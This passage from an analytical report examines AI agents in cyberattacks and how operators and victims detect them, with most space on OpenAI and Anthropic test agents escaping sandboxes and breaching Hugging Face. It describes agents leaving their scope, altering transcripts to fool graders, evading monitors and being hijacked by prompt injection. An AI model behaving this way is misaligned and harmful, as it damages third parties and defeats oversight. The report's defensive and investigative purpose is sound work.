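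The attacker's agents also went outside their assigned scope. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, yet GreyNoise's breakdown includes 20 compromised installations in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China. GreyNoise doesn't know why. The agents may have ignored the list, or the free database the attacker used to match network addresses to countries may have placed those addresses in the wrong countries.

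GreyNoise had been watching the attacker's server since early July because of attacks on other products. Its timeline follows the attacker's workspace almost minute by minute, and includes a prompt for the attacker's permission to continue and a bug the software found and fixed on its own mid-campaign. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes similar evidence from infrastructure the attacker had left exposed. Time-stamped files recorded finished work, obstacles, ideas to try next and interruptions by the user, much like a coding agent's working notes.

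Investigators can use such files as a laboratory uses transcripts, and the files show more about who did the work than a victim's logs could. GreyNoise also published network addresses and file signatures that any PaperCut customer can use to check whether this attacker got in. The addresses and signatures can't show that an agent carried out the attack, and the evidence for that comes from the attacker's own files. Two companies concluded that an agent was responsible, although they may have been reading material from the same server.

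Anthropic could ban the accounts that GTG-1002 used, but that may not have been possible here. OpenAI supplied the harness but not the model, so it may not have been able to see the attack. DeepSeek lets people download some of its models, and GreyNoise doesn't say whether the attacker did this or paid for access to a model on someone else's servers, where the server operator could have seen the requests.

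Ordinary defences still worked in places. A Cloudflare filter stopped the attacker at one server, and customers who had installed the update in the four days after the advisory were not exposed to these flaws. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes another attack that failed against sensible settings. Researchers recovered the full session log, which showed an agent choosing its own targets after a single prompt from a person. When the first product it targeted had too few vulnerable installations, the agent compared ten product families to find one with more. An organisation can so become a target just by running popular software, without a person choosing it.

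### From days to hours in India

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework in 2025, but a year later criminals could download one. CERT-In's October notice, which also covered the laboratories' stray agents, warned of a financially motivated campaign that used free toolkits made for security testers to attack Indian organisations. ARTEX, the framework in the WorkOS case, is the same kind of toolkit. CERT-In found large numbers of copies, some renamed, running on servers in several countries, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*.

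In this campaign, CERT-In found that AI tools had cut the time between first access and final damage "from days to a few hours". Several agents worked in parallel, sometimes for days at a stretch. Organisations that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days. A company that checks its security alerts each morning could therefore miss the whole attack, and one that closes only the opening the attackers used may have little time to find the others.

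CERT-In investigates break-ins itself, so it is well placed to know. It found the criminal campaign through its own search for threats, according to Aryan (2026), *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*. The copied toolkits are also more direct evidence that such software was running than suspiciously fast traffic would be. But Mint's *India issues first ever AI agent cyber-attack warning* reports that the agency gave no scale for the breaches and named no criminal group. "Days to hours" is therefore an expert's summary, which others cannot check without knowing the number of cases or the earlier attacks CERT-In compared them with.

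CERT-In was more cautious about a series of thefts from Indian lenders, which it had described six days earlier. Intruders stole the digital keys that a lender's systems use to order payments from a bank, and sent money to accounts set up to receive it. CERT-In said that the time between break-in and fraud had shortened there too, but said only that the thieves may have used AI-assisted tools. That caution is sensible because attackers have used fast automatic programs for decades, so speed alone doesn't show that an agent was at work.

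### Hijacked agents

An attacker can also take over someone else's agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. This can work because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't always distinguish the two.

Suppose a software company has an agent sort bug reports from the public. One report contains a paragraph telling the agent to look up the company's access keys and include them in its public reply. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the keys without breaking into anything. If the attacker then uses one to enter a customer's system, the customer's logs will show a login by the software company. The company operates the agent but is also the first victim, so investigators who trace the attack only as far as the operator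 would blame the wrong party.

The danger is well documented in coding agents, which often hold valuable credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid people who found flaws in their agents but were reluctant to publish advisories about the flaws. No established procedure exists for disclosing such flaws. A company that runs one of these agents may therefore not learn that it needs to update the agent or change its settings.

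The Next Web also cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. Attacks that researchers adapted to the agent's defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. That figure measures what a determined attacker could achieve, not how often agents are hijacked in practice. Add-ons increase the risk. An audit of nearly 4,000 "skills", the add-ons offered on the agent marketplace ClawHub, found critical flaws in 13.4 per cent of them. An agent that trusts an add-on as much as its operator's instructions can spread the effects of one bad add-on to everything it works on.

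One safeguard is to have the agent ask its user before it runs a command. This helps only if the prompt can't be bypassed and the user reads it. In the May 2026 version of its bug bounty rules, Anthropic said it was working on a broader fix for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. The same rules make users responsible for the consequences if they let Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs those files.

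### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, a startup called Cathedral sent agents into Anthropic's business systems. Its claim to be testing security was at least partly true, unlike GTG-1002's. Cathedral reported its findings in early October through Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws in the company's systems and pays for what they find. The Washington Post made the case public on October 26.

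Former members of DOGE, the US government's short-lived cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells cyber services to federal agencies. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried to hack Anthropic for a few days and failed, then its agents succeeded in less than 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because, according to Anthropic's account as relayed by Inc. Russia, the researchers had spent those days on Anthropic's own software before Cathedral turned to outside products. The agents may have succeeded sooner because they were faster or because the second target was easier.

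The two companies agree on much of what followed. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and staff Slack messages. Anthropic describes this as a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says the agents did not reach source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or model weights. Anthropic had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral's report, and it shut off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

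Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. Anthropic says that Cathedral broke them by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and that it exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic handles outside software suppliers, which could be true whether or not Cathedral broke the rules.

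Anthropic's invitation to testers comes with conditions, at least in the May version of its rules. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. They must avoid reading or acquiring data, keep none of it, and report any they come across by accident. In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith. Some coverage treats the invitation itself as sufficient authorisation. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, for example, calls the work "authorized testing".

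Reaching three kinds of confidential record looks like more than Cathedral needed to prove one flaw. Cathedral could answer that Anthropic's rules also allow testers to combine several flaws in one report when needed to demonstrate the impact. The dispute therefore depends on how many records the agents opened, whether Cathedral kept any, and what its report left out, none of which is public. The rules leave the decision on good faith to Anthropic alone, although it can hardly be a neutral judge of this dispute.

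### Permission for an agent that explores

Rules of this kind suit a person who confirms that a weakness exists, then stops and reports it. An agent told to find ways into a company has no such natural stopping point. It learns what a system contains by reading some of it, and uses each success to attempt the next step. By the time a person looks at the results, the agent may have continued for hours after it had enough proof.

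Whoever authorises an exploring agent therefore has to specify when it must stop as well as where it may go. A tester could end each run at the first confirmed entry and have a person decide whether the owner's rules allow another step. GTG-1002 had similar approval points but used them to serve its own aims, whereas a careful tester needs them to stay within the owner's limits. This would make tests slower, and Cathedral's 12 hours might have become several days.

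The duty to report everything is also harder to meet with agents. A person can usually remember which files they opened, but a company that runs agents for hours can give the owner a full list only if it keeps complete transcripts and reads them. An incomplete report might come from carelessness rather than concealment, but either way the owner doesn't know which credentials to replace or which customers to tell.

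Under its rules, Anthropic also invites tests only of "Anthropic's systems". If the flawed business software ran on its supplier's computers, Cathedral may have needed the supplier's permission as well. Public accounts don't identify the products or where they ran. Cathedral told the suppliers about the flaws, and Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed the repairs. Whether a tester who oversteps an invitation also breaks the law depends on the country.

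An agent can't determine on its own whether it has permission. GTG-1002 told Claude that it was doing authorised security work, and an honest tester would say the same, so proof has to come from outside the conversation. Anthropic's bounty rules require testers to create accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme, and to put their HackerOne name in every request. Defenders can then match logged traffic to a known tester and ask them to stop. It's unclear from the published accounts whether Cathedral's agents identified themselves this way.

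## How the operator finds out

When an agent breaks into another organisation by accident, its operator usually has the best evidence, because it keeps the transcripts and many of the network logs, but it may still not notice the intrusion. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls logs that nobody queries "archaeology", because they can prove what happened only after the damage is done. Anthropic, for example, had the transcripts of its incidents for months before anyone searched them for intrusions. Hugging Face, however, found its intruder itself, so the firm is wrong to suggest that none of the affected companies noticed anything.

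### What each source can show

Network and identity alerts can arrive within minutes, and they don't depend on what the agent writes about itself. For example, monitoring software can recognise a port sweep (a search for services that will accept a connection) from the traffic alone. Identity alerts come from the systems that control what each user and program may do, and can show a program requesting rights it doesn't normally use.

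These alerts show what happened but not why. In a hacking test, agents are supposed to scan machines and look for credentials, so traffic that would alarm a bank's security staff may look like normal work. Many of OpenAI's agents also logged in to the package server with the same credentials, so the login name alone could not show which agent had done what.

An outage is a cruder signal. It shows that something has overloaded or broken a system, but it comes late, and an agent that works quietly never causes one.

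Transcripts can show an agent's purpose, because they contain its commands and its stated reasons. An operator can have software read them during the run, while there is still time to intervene, or search them afterwards. A model developer can also monitor its customers' accounts for misuse, which is often the only way it can observe an agent that somebody else operates.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

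OpenAI's staff received four warnings before they connected the company's agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. The table is based on OpenAI's account in its technical report.

| Date | Signal | What staff knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were doing both | None that OpenAI has described |
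| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server failed | Someone had taken administrator-level control of the server | Staff rebuilt the server, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
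| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual identity requests | The activity came from an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the runs that day |

June 27 was probably the best chance to prevent what followed. The responders had worked out what the agents were doing with the package server. They had not discovered that agents had gained administrator rights the evening before, but those agents did not run their own commands on the server until June 29. Stopping the run might have prevented the takeover, though some test results would have been lost.

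OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue. Once the responders had traced the alert to a hacking test, they may have regarded a port sweep as ordinary behaviour. If so, finding the source made them less concerned, when they should have been more concerned because an agent was using a trusted server to reach other systems.

By July 5 the evidence was much stronger. Responders found an unauthorised user account, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not then know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May.

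The people leading the July 5 response therefore treated the incident as a compromised server. They lacked the information to see it as a problem with the agents, which could pool what they learned and try again. Resuming the tests two days later was a mistake given what others in the company already knew, although the response leaders may not have known enough to see that.

Detection was difficult partly because the warnings fell within different specialities. Security staff handle port sweeps, while agents leaving notes for one another might look like a matter for researchers who study model behaviour. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may order a halt.

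OpenAI reports no alert between July 8, when agents got back online, and July 19. On July 9, its network controls blocked a direct connection, which was a strong sign of an escape, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the block alerted anyone.

The July 19 alert was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. That attack was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion there had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role only on July 20, when the two companies compared findings. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the agents.

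The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running the package server and created a new administrator account.

### The review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic had no comparable series of alerts. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended.

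Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A company that reviews a random tenth of its runs has about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of six bad runs, but only a 10 per cent chance of including an incident confined to a single run. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its sample, but two of the three incidents it disclosed in July were each confined to a single run.

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check properly whether Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic, the review began on July 23, and reviewers found transcripts showing possible internet access that day. By the next day they had identified all three incidents and the six runs behind them.

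The speed of that work shows how easily Anthropic could have found the intrusions earlier. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress called it troubling that the earliest incident, which they dated to April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic did not find an earlier incident, from January, until August.

The first review missed the January incident because nobody had searched its transcript, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

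Even with a complete set of files, a search for internet access would also miss some intrusions. An agent might reach another organisation through an internal network link, or cause effects that never appear in its transcript. For example, when Mythos 5 published its package, the code ran on computers that the agent had not chosen and might never have received any data from. A transcript search can find the upload, but counting the affected machines requires other records.

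Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for signs such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much better evidence than the first review, although the wording does not rule out milder cases. Finding the four known incidents again is also a limited test. They all came from the same contractor's environments and involved the same kind of mistake, so a search can find them and still miss an unfamiliar kind of intrusion.

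### Why rare events produce false alarms

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. When bad runs are this rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good ones. On average, it would catch 5.94 of the six bad runs and raise 141 false alarms across the 141,000 good runs. Its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, would be 5.94 divided by 146.94, or about 4 per cent.

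For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good run in 23,500. Adding a second check is usually easier than building a detector that accurate. If a reviewer dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept every genuine one, about seven false alarms would remain alongside the six real cases. This works only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector, and they probably will make the same mistakes if both rely on the agent's explanation of what it was doing.

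Whether 4 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. For a one-off review, 147 transcripts are manageable, though each may record many hours of work. If an alarm only ends an evaluation run, the operator loses just 141 good runs out of 141,000. If every alarm wakes an engineer, staff may soon stop expecting alarms to be serious.

False alarms are a harder problem for live monitors that judge each action separately. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published a working package. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about three-quarters of runs that long.

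The figure of one in 23,500 is useful for this exercise but is not a general risk of intrusion. Four of the six runs involved the same model, task and business, so they are closer to one event than to four. All six depended on the fault in Irregular's environments. The count would probably have been zero if Irregular had closed the connection, and it could have been much higher if another popular task had used a real company's name. A margin of error that treats the runs as independent would therefore be far too narrow.

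The rate also depends on which runs Anthropic included. Its later search found a seventh affected run outside the original 141,006. In its July test, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, and 10 of 122 runs (about one in 12) involved unsanctioned actions. The two tests used different models and tasks and counted different behaviour, so neither rate can be used to predict the other or the rate in a customer's office.

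### How far to trust a transcript

A transcript is good evidence of which commands an agent issued but weaker evidence of why. To test the reasons Mythos 5 had given, Anthropic changed the evidence available to the model at points in its run and restarted it from there. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains much less of its behaviour than a reader of the transcript might conclude.

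An agent's mistaken reading can also affect the software that monitors it. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through monitors not designed to detect escapes from a test. The table shows the share of the agent's actions or turns that each monitor would have flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer hacking classifiers | More than 40% | More than 40% | More than 40% |
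| Claude Code's auto mode, which can block risky actions | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, mainly because the agent described the harm |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the agent's view that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left only instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions. In the research model's case, however, the monitor probably needed the agent's own description to detect the harm. It seems best to run the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning.

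These tests show what the monitors would have caught in three known incidents, but not how often they would interrupt harmless work. Anthropic does not use the customer classifiers or auto mode in hacking evaluations because they flag too much.

Transcripts can also be incomplete. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it noted gaps in the data OpenAI first supplied, and OpenAI invited METR back to work on a fuller set. METR reports that even the final set of about 1,300 transcripts left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. Anthropic's own files also had gaps, so investigators should check early whether the number of transcripts matches the number of runs.

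Some agents tried to mislead automated graders, and METR found small-scale alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, so operators also need network records that agents can't reach. A log kept on a separate system can confirm that a connection took place and when, whatever the transcript contains. Operators need to protect these records well. According to OpenAI, the secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, though it doesn't report that they used them.

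### What an alarm can still prevent

Live detection can prevent an intrusion. There was ample time for this in the Mythos 5 run, and OpenAI's agents had been online for more than three days when they first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

The monitoring in AISI's test detected the agents only after they had acted against outsiders, but AISI could still contain them quickly.

A retrospective review can limit the consequences of an intrusion that has already happened. The operator can close the fault before other agents use it, and can tell the affected organisation which passwords to replace. Anthropic did both as part of its review. A retrospective review can also search for behaviour that nobody had anticipated when the run took place, while a live monitor usually detects only what its designers thought to look for. OpenAI discovered some of the habits its models had learned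 in training by rereading old records.

Both companies have since moved towards live monitoring. OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents. It is extending this to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

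OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it. On June 27 staff received an alert, correctly traced it and let the run continue.

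The new rule for pausing may therefore matter more than the new monitor. Previously, a test continued unless someone decided that an alert was serious enough to stop it, but now it pauses unless someone shows that the alert is harmless. The port sweep would probably have led to a pause under the new rule, because the responders had confirmed that agents were misusing the server.

OpenAI is also adding sensors to its machines, planting decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and setting up alerts for attempts to get around network limits. In a hacking test, decoys avoid some false alarms because an agent may have good reason to scan its assigned target but has none to use a fake password planted outside it.

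Anthropic now uses a classifier to block escape attempts in its evaluations. It has put a version of that classifier into its higher-risk training environments and extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, using a monitor given the scope of the exercise. If a run leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

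It is sensible to require that the monitor be given the scope, because without it an attack on a real company may look the same as an attack on a fictional one. But the scope has to be accurate. In its prompt, Anthropic wrongly told Claude that the test was offline, and a monitor given the same statement might have made the same mistake as the agent. Records of actual connections guard against this.

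### Monitoring customers' accounts

When customers run the agents, the model developer has the requests sent to its model, but not the customers' network logs or control over their computers. Anthropic found the GTG-1002 espionage campaign through these requests, because accounts were making them faster than any person could type.

Developers look at both the content and the pattern of requests. A classifier checks the content and can block a single dangerous step. Anthropic found that its customer classifiers flagged many steps in each of the three incidents before the agent reached the internet, and one flag is enough to end a session. The company believes such an attack would now be very difficult to carry out through its protected models.

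That conclusion may not extend to attackers who hide their activity. GTG-1002 divided its work into small jobs that each looked legitimate, so a classifier reading one job might have found nothing wrong. Reviewing an account's requests together can reveal the attack, but attackers can spread the work over several accounts, and a security company testing its clients' defences may produce much the same pattern.

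False alarms also do more harm here than in a laboratory. Suspending an account may halt a customer's business, while stopping a test run only wastes some computing time. If a developer wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of a million accounts, a thousand innocent customers would be affected. It therefore makes sense to block the suspicious request first and investigate before banning anyone. For less serious cases, the customer may be the best person to alert. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, asks the user how to proceed once it has blocked three actions in a row.

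The account holder may also be a victim. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its API keys and spent a substantial amount of its credits. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a model at the account holder's expense. If attackers use a stolen key for an intrusion, the developer's records will initially point to the key's owner. A developer that treats the account holder as the attacker could cut off the person best placed to confirm the theft.

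If attackers run a downloaded model themselves, there is no account to monitor, so discovery depends on the affected organisation or on outsiders who happen to observe the attack.

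## How the affected organisation detects and traces an intrusion

Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems and shut them out a week before OpenAI realised whose agents they were. Few other affected organisations have done as well. The first two companies that Anthropic contacted about Claude's break-ins had apparently not noticed them, and the Indian organisations seem to have learned of the intrusions into their systems only after AI developers told CERT-In. Services Australia's systems also failed to detect the agent in its statistics portal.

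### Why an agent can go unnoticed

Security software mostly looks for unusual activity, and a login with a valid credential looks like normal use by its owner. An agent that has taken over a program is just as hard to spot, because its commands run under the program's own identity. The security company Elastic warns that these commands may look in the logs like the work of a legitimate account. At Hugging Face, according to AuthMind, another security company, an agent logged in to an internal database with a password it had read earlier from a compromised worker's settings, so the login was technically valid.

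An agent may also need very little time. If it logs in once, copies a table and never returns, it leaves a few lines in the logs among millions of ordinary entries, and the defenders have no later activity to detect.

Sparse logs make both problems worse. Many servers record which page a visitor requested but not the data they returned, so the owner may know that someone queried a customer database without knowing whose records they read. Dubach similarly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't mean that no data left the system.

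Companies also delete old logs to save space. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal almost exactly 90 days after the intrusion, so logs kept for 90 days would have been about to be deleted. Anthropic found its January incident in August, months after such logs would have been deleted. An organisation that depends on the operator to tell it about an intrusion needs to keep its logs for at least as long as operators take to find one. A year would have covered both cases. If keeping everything costs too much, records of logins, credential use and outgoing connections are probably the ones to save.

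### Weak signals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, separating likely attacks from routine activity. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writes in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents' early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate. Hugging Face says it identified the compromise by correlating such signals.

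Correlating unusual events on the same machine reduces false alarms. In a hypothetical company with 10,000 machines, each machine has a 1 per cent chance per day of each of three harmless events: an unusual login, an unusual download and contact with an unfamiliar address. Alerting on each event separately would produce about 300 false alarms a day. If the events are independent, all three will occur on the same machine on the same day only about once in 100 days. Real events aren't fully independent, because a software update can cause all three, but the combination is still far rarer than any one of them.

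Correlating signals helps only if someone acts promptly on the resulting alert. Cato Networks (2026) and AuthMind, both of which sell security products, conclude that Hugging Face's system connected the signals but gave the result too low a priority. Hugging Face's repairs support this conclusion. The break-in began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Almost 58 hours passed between the first theft of a worker's files and the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

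The agents failed often in that time, and each failure gave the defenders a chance to detect them. AuthMind reports that Hugging Face's systems refused 84 of their operations against a store of credentials. If monitoring had a 1 per cent chance of picking up each refusal, independently of the others, it would have had a 57 per cent chance of picking up at least one. With a 5 per cent chance per refusal, that rises to about 99 per cent. A report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites modelling with a similar result, in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances of success (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). The benefit depends on logging refusals as well as successes, and on the intruder having to keep trying.

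Elastic recommends watching for outcomes that an intruder can hardly avoid, even when a trusted program produces them. A worker that normally processes data might, for example, start a command shell, collect passwords and use them somewhere new, or contact an unfamiliar address. This approach seems sound against an attacker that keeps changing its methods. But Elastic sells the detection rules it recommends. It also replayed the intrusion using public reports and mock data, so the exercise can't show whether alerts from its rules would have stood out in Hugging Face's real traffic.

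### Turning 17,600 actions into a timeline

Hugging Face's own logs showed only part of what the agents had done. While stopping the intrusion, its responders recovered some of the agents' logs from the relay on Modal, according to the summary that Schneier reprints. These contained the commands the agents had sent, and Hugging Face's logs recorded what arrived and what happened next. The company matched the two sets, using a language model to decrypt most of the agents' encrypted material. This gave it 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups, which it arranged in nine phases.

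Suppose the relay's log shows a command to list the passwords stored in a cluster, sent at 02:10:05, 02:10:07 and 02:10:09. The cluster's log shows two refusals and then a success, all with the same stolen credential. An analyst matches these six entries by time and credential and groups them into one event, the intruder listing the passwords at 02:10:09. The company then knows which passwords to replace. Such events form a timeline when put in order, and a run of events with the same purpose, such as searching for credentials, forms a phase.

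Hugging Face's groups averaged fewer than three actions each, which left far too many groups for a person to read quickly, so the phases matter. Grouping can also introduce errors. If two systems' clocks differ by a minute, the analyst may match a command to the wrong result. Two agents sending identical commands may also look like one agent retrying.

Hugging Face had AI agents do most of this work. They reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real effects from noise. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. A model can misread a log, so someone still has to check the important conclusions against the original entries.

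According to SC Media, the outside threat-intelligence team that found the agents' public repositories also retrieved 510 of the 544 files. These included the agents' tools, the output of their commands and largely intact stolen files. The team could use them to partly reconstruct the operation command by command, but the uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

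Even a good reconstruction from the affected organisation's side leaves out a lot, such as how many agents took part. Hugging Face described "an autonomous AI agent system" in its first notice and referred to "the agent" in its later timeline. METR could count about 700 agents in the attack only because it had OpenAI's transcripts.

What the agents left behind also made the clean-up harder. Lee reports that responders found long passages of text the agents had written to themselves, and benchmark code that the responders could not distinguish from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding is expensive, but it can cost less than proving that every suspicious file is harmless.

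### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through their developers' commercial services. This required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, the attack data and the credentials it contained stayed within the company.

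The refusals are defensible because a responder who asks a model to decode an attack program, explain how it works and find out why part of it failed is asking for the same help as an attacker with a broken program. A developer also cannot rely on the user's word, since the GTG-1002 attackers claimed to be doing defensive work. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. In this case, though, the filters hindered only the defender, because OpenAI had switched them off for the attacking agents.

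One remedy is to vet the user instead of the request. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, programmes that restrict their most capable hacking models to approved users. An approved responder could have a model examine material that the filters would otherwise block.

Such programmes help only organisations that join before they need them, and few small businesses are likely to think of joining early. Glasswing already existed in May, when Mittelsteadt and colleagues praised it, but Hugging Face still met refusals in July. Approved users still have to send stolen passwords and attack data to another company, and an attacker could steal an approved account.

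Lee advises testing an open-weight model in advance: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This seems right for a company with enough computing power, as long as such models stay legal. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Attackers benefit from downloadable models too, but a ban in one country would probably deprive law-abiding defenders of them first.

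### Telling an agent from a person or a script

Hugging Face's investigators described thousands of small decisions made one after another, according to Shivam in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. This pattern suggests an agent, because a script follows fixed instructions and a person has to think, type and sleep, while an agent can change its approach and keep going.

Most of the signs below come from Elastic, the Cloud Security Alliance and Lee. Each has another possible explanation.

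| Sign | What defenders may see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Varied commands at a steady rate, day and night | A script, or people working in shifts |
| Parallel activity | Many short-lived machines attacking at once | One person running a script on rented servers |
| Needless retries | A successful action repeated seconds later | A faulty script, or two people who aren't coordinating |
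| Uneven skill | A sophisticated attack followed by a malformed command | A novice using an expert's tools |
| Generated text | Plans and comments left among the commands | A person pasting in a chatbot's code |
| Leaked purpose | Names of benchmark tasks in searches | A person interested in the same benchmark |
| Response to planted text | The intruder obeys an instruction left as bait | A curious person, or a script that processes whatever it reads |

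Even the tempo of an intrusion reveals less than talk of "machine speed" suggests. The actions Hugging Face recovered averaged fewer than three a minute over the whole campaign and about five a minute on the busiest day. A person could keep up that pace for an hour, though not for four and a half days. The true rate was probably higher because the records are incomplete, but defenders usually have to judge from records like these.

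Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion in May 2026 that the security company Sysdig attributed to an agent. Starting from a publicly accessible programming notebook, the intruder copied a database in under an hour, using 11 outgoing network addresses. A skilled person with prepared scripts could have done the same, so neither the speed nor the number of addresses would be enough alone to show that an agent was responsible.

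The signs are more useful together. Steady activity over several days is unlikely to come from a lone person, and if it also changes approach sensibly, it is unlikely to come from a simple script. Elastic advises defenders to use such signs as context for other alerts and not to block traffic because of a single sign. Some signs may also disappear as agents improve. For example, Elastic suggests that agents repeat successful actions because they have lost track of what they did, a weakness that developers have good reason to fix.

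Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the signatures of agents to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks, and to go out of date sooner. They cite malware that Google documented in 2025, which prompted a language model to rewrite its code every hour. They also warn that hostile agents may blend in with the agents a company uses to run its systems. A company that runs many agents will learn little from discovering that unfamiliar activity comes from an agent.

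It hardly matters during an attack whether the intruder is an AI agent, because the company has to shut it out either way. It matters more afterwards, because an AI laboratory may hold a transcript of everything the agent did.

### Decoys and planted text

A honeypot is a decoy system or credential. Any use of it is good evidence of an intrusion, as with the decoys that OpenAI is planting. Lee argues that decoys work particularly well against agents, because agents can't easily tell a fake credential from a real one. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this argument. Agents there tested the user credentials they found and shared the working ones, so a planted credential might well have raised an alarm before the agents reached the workers.

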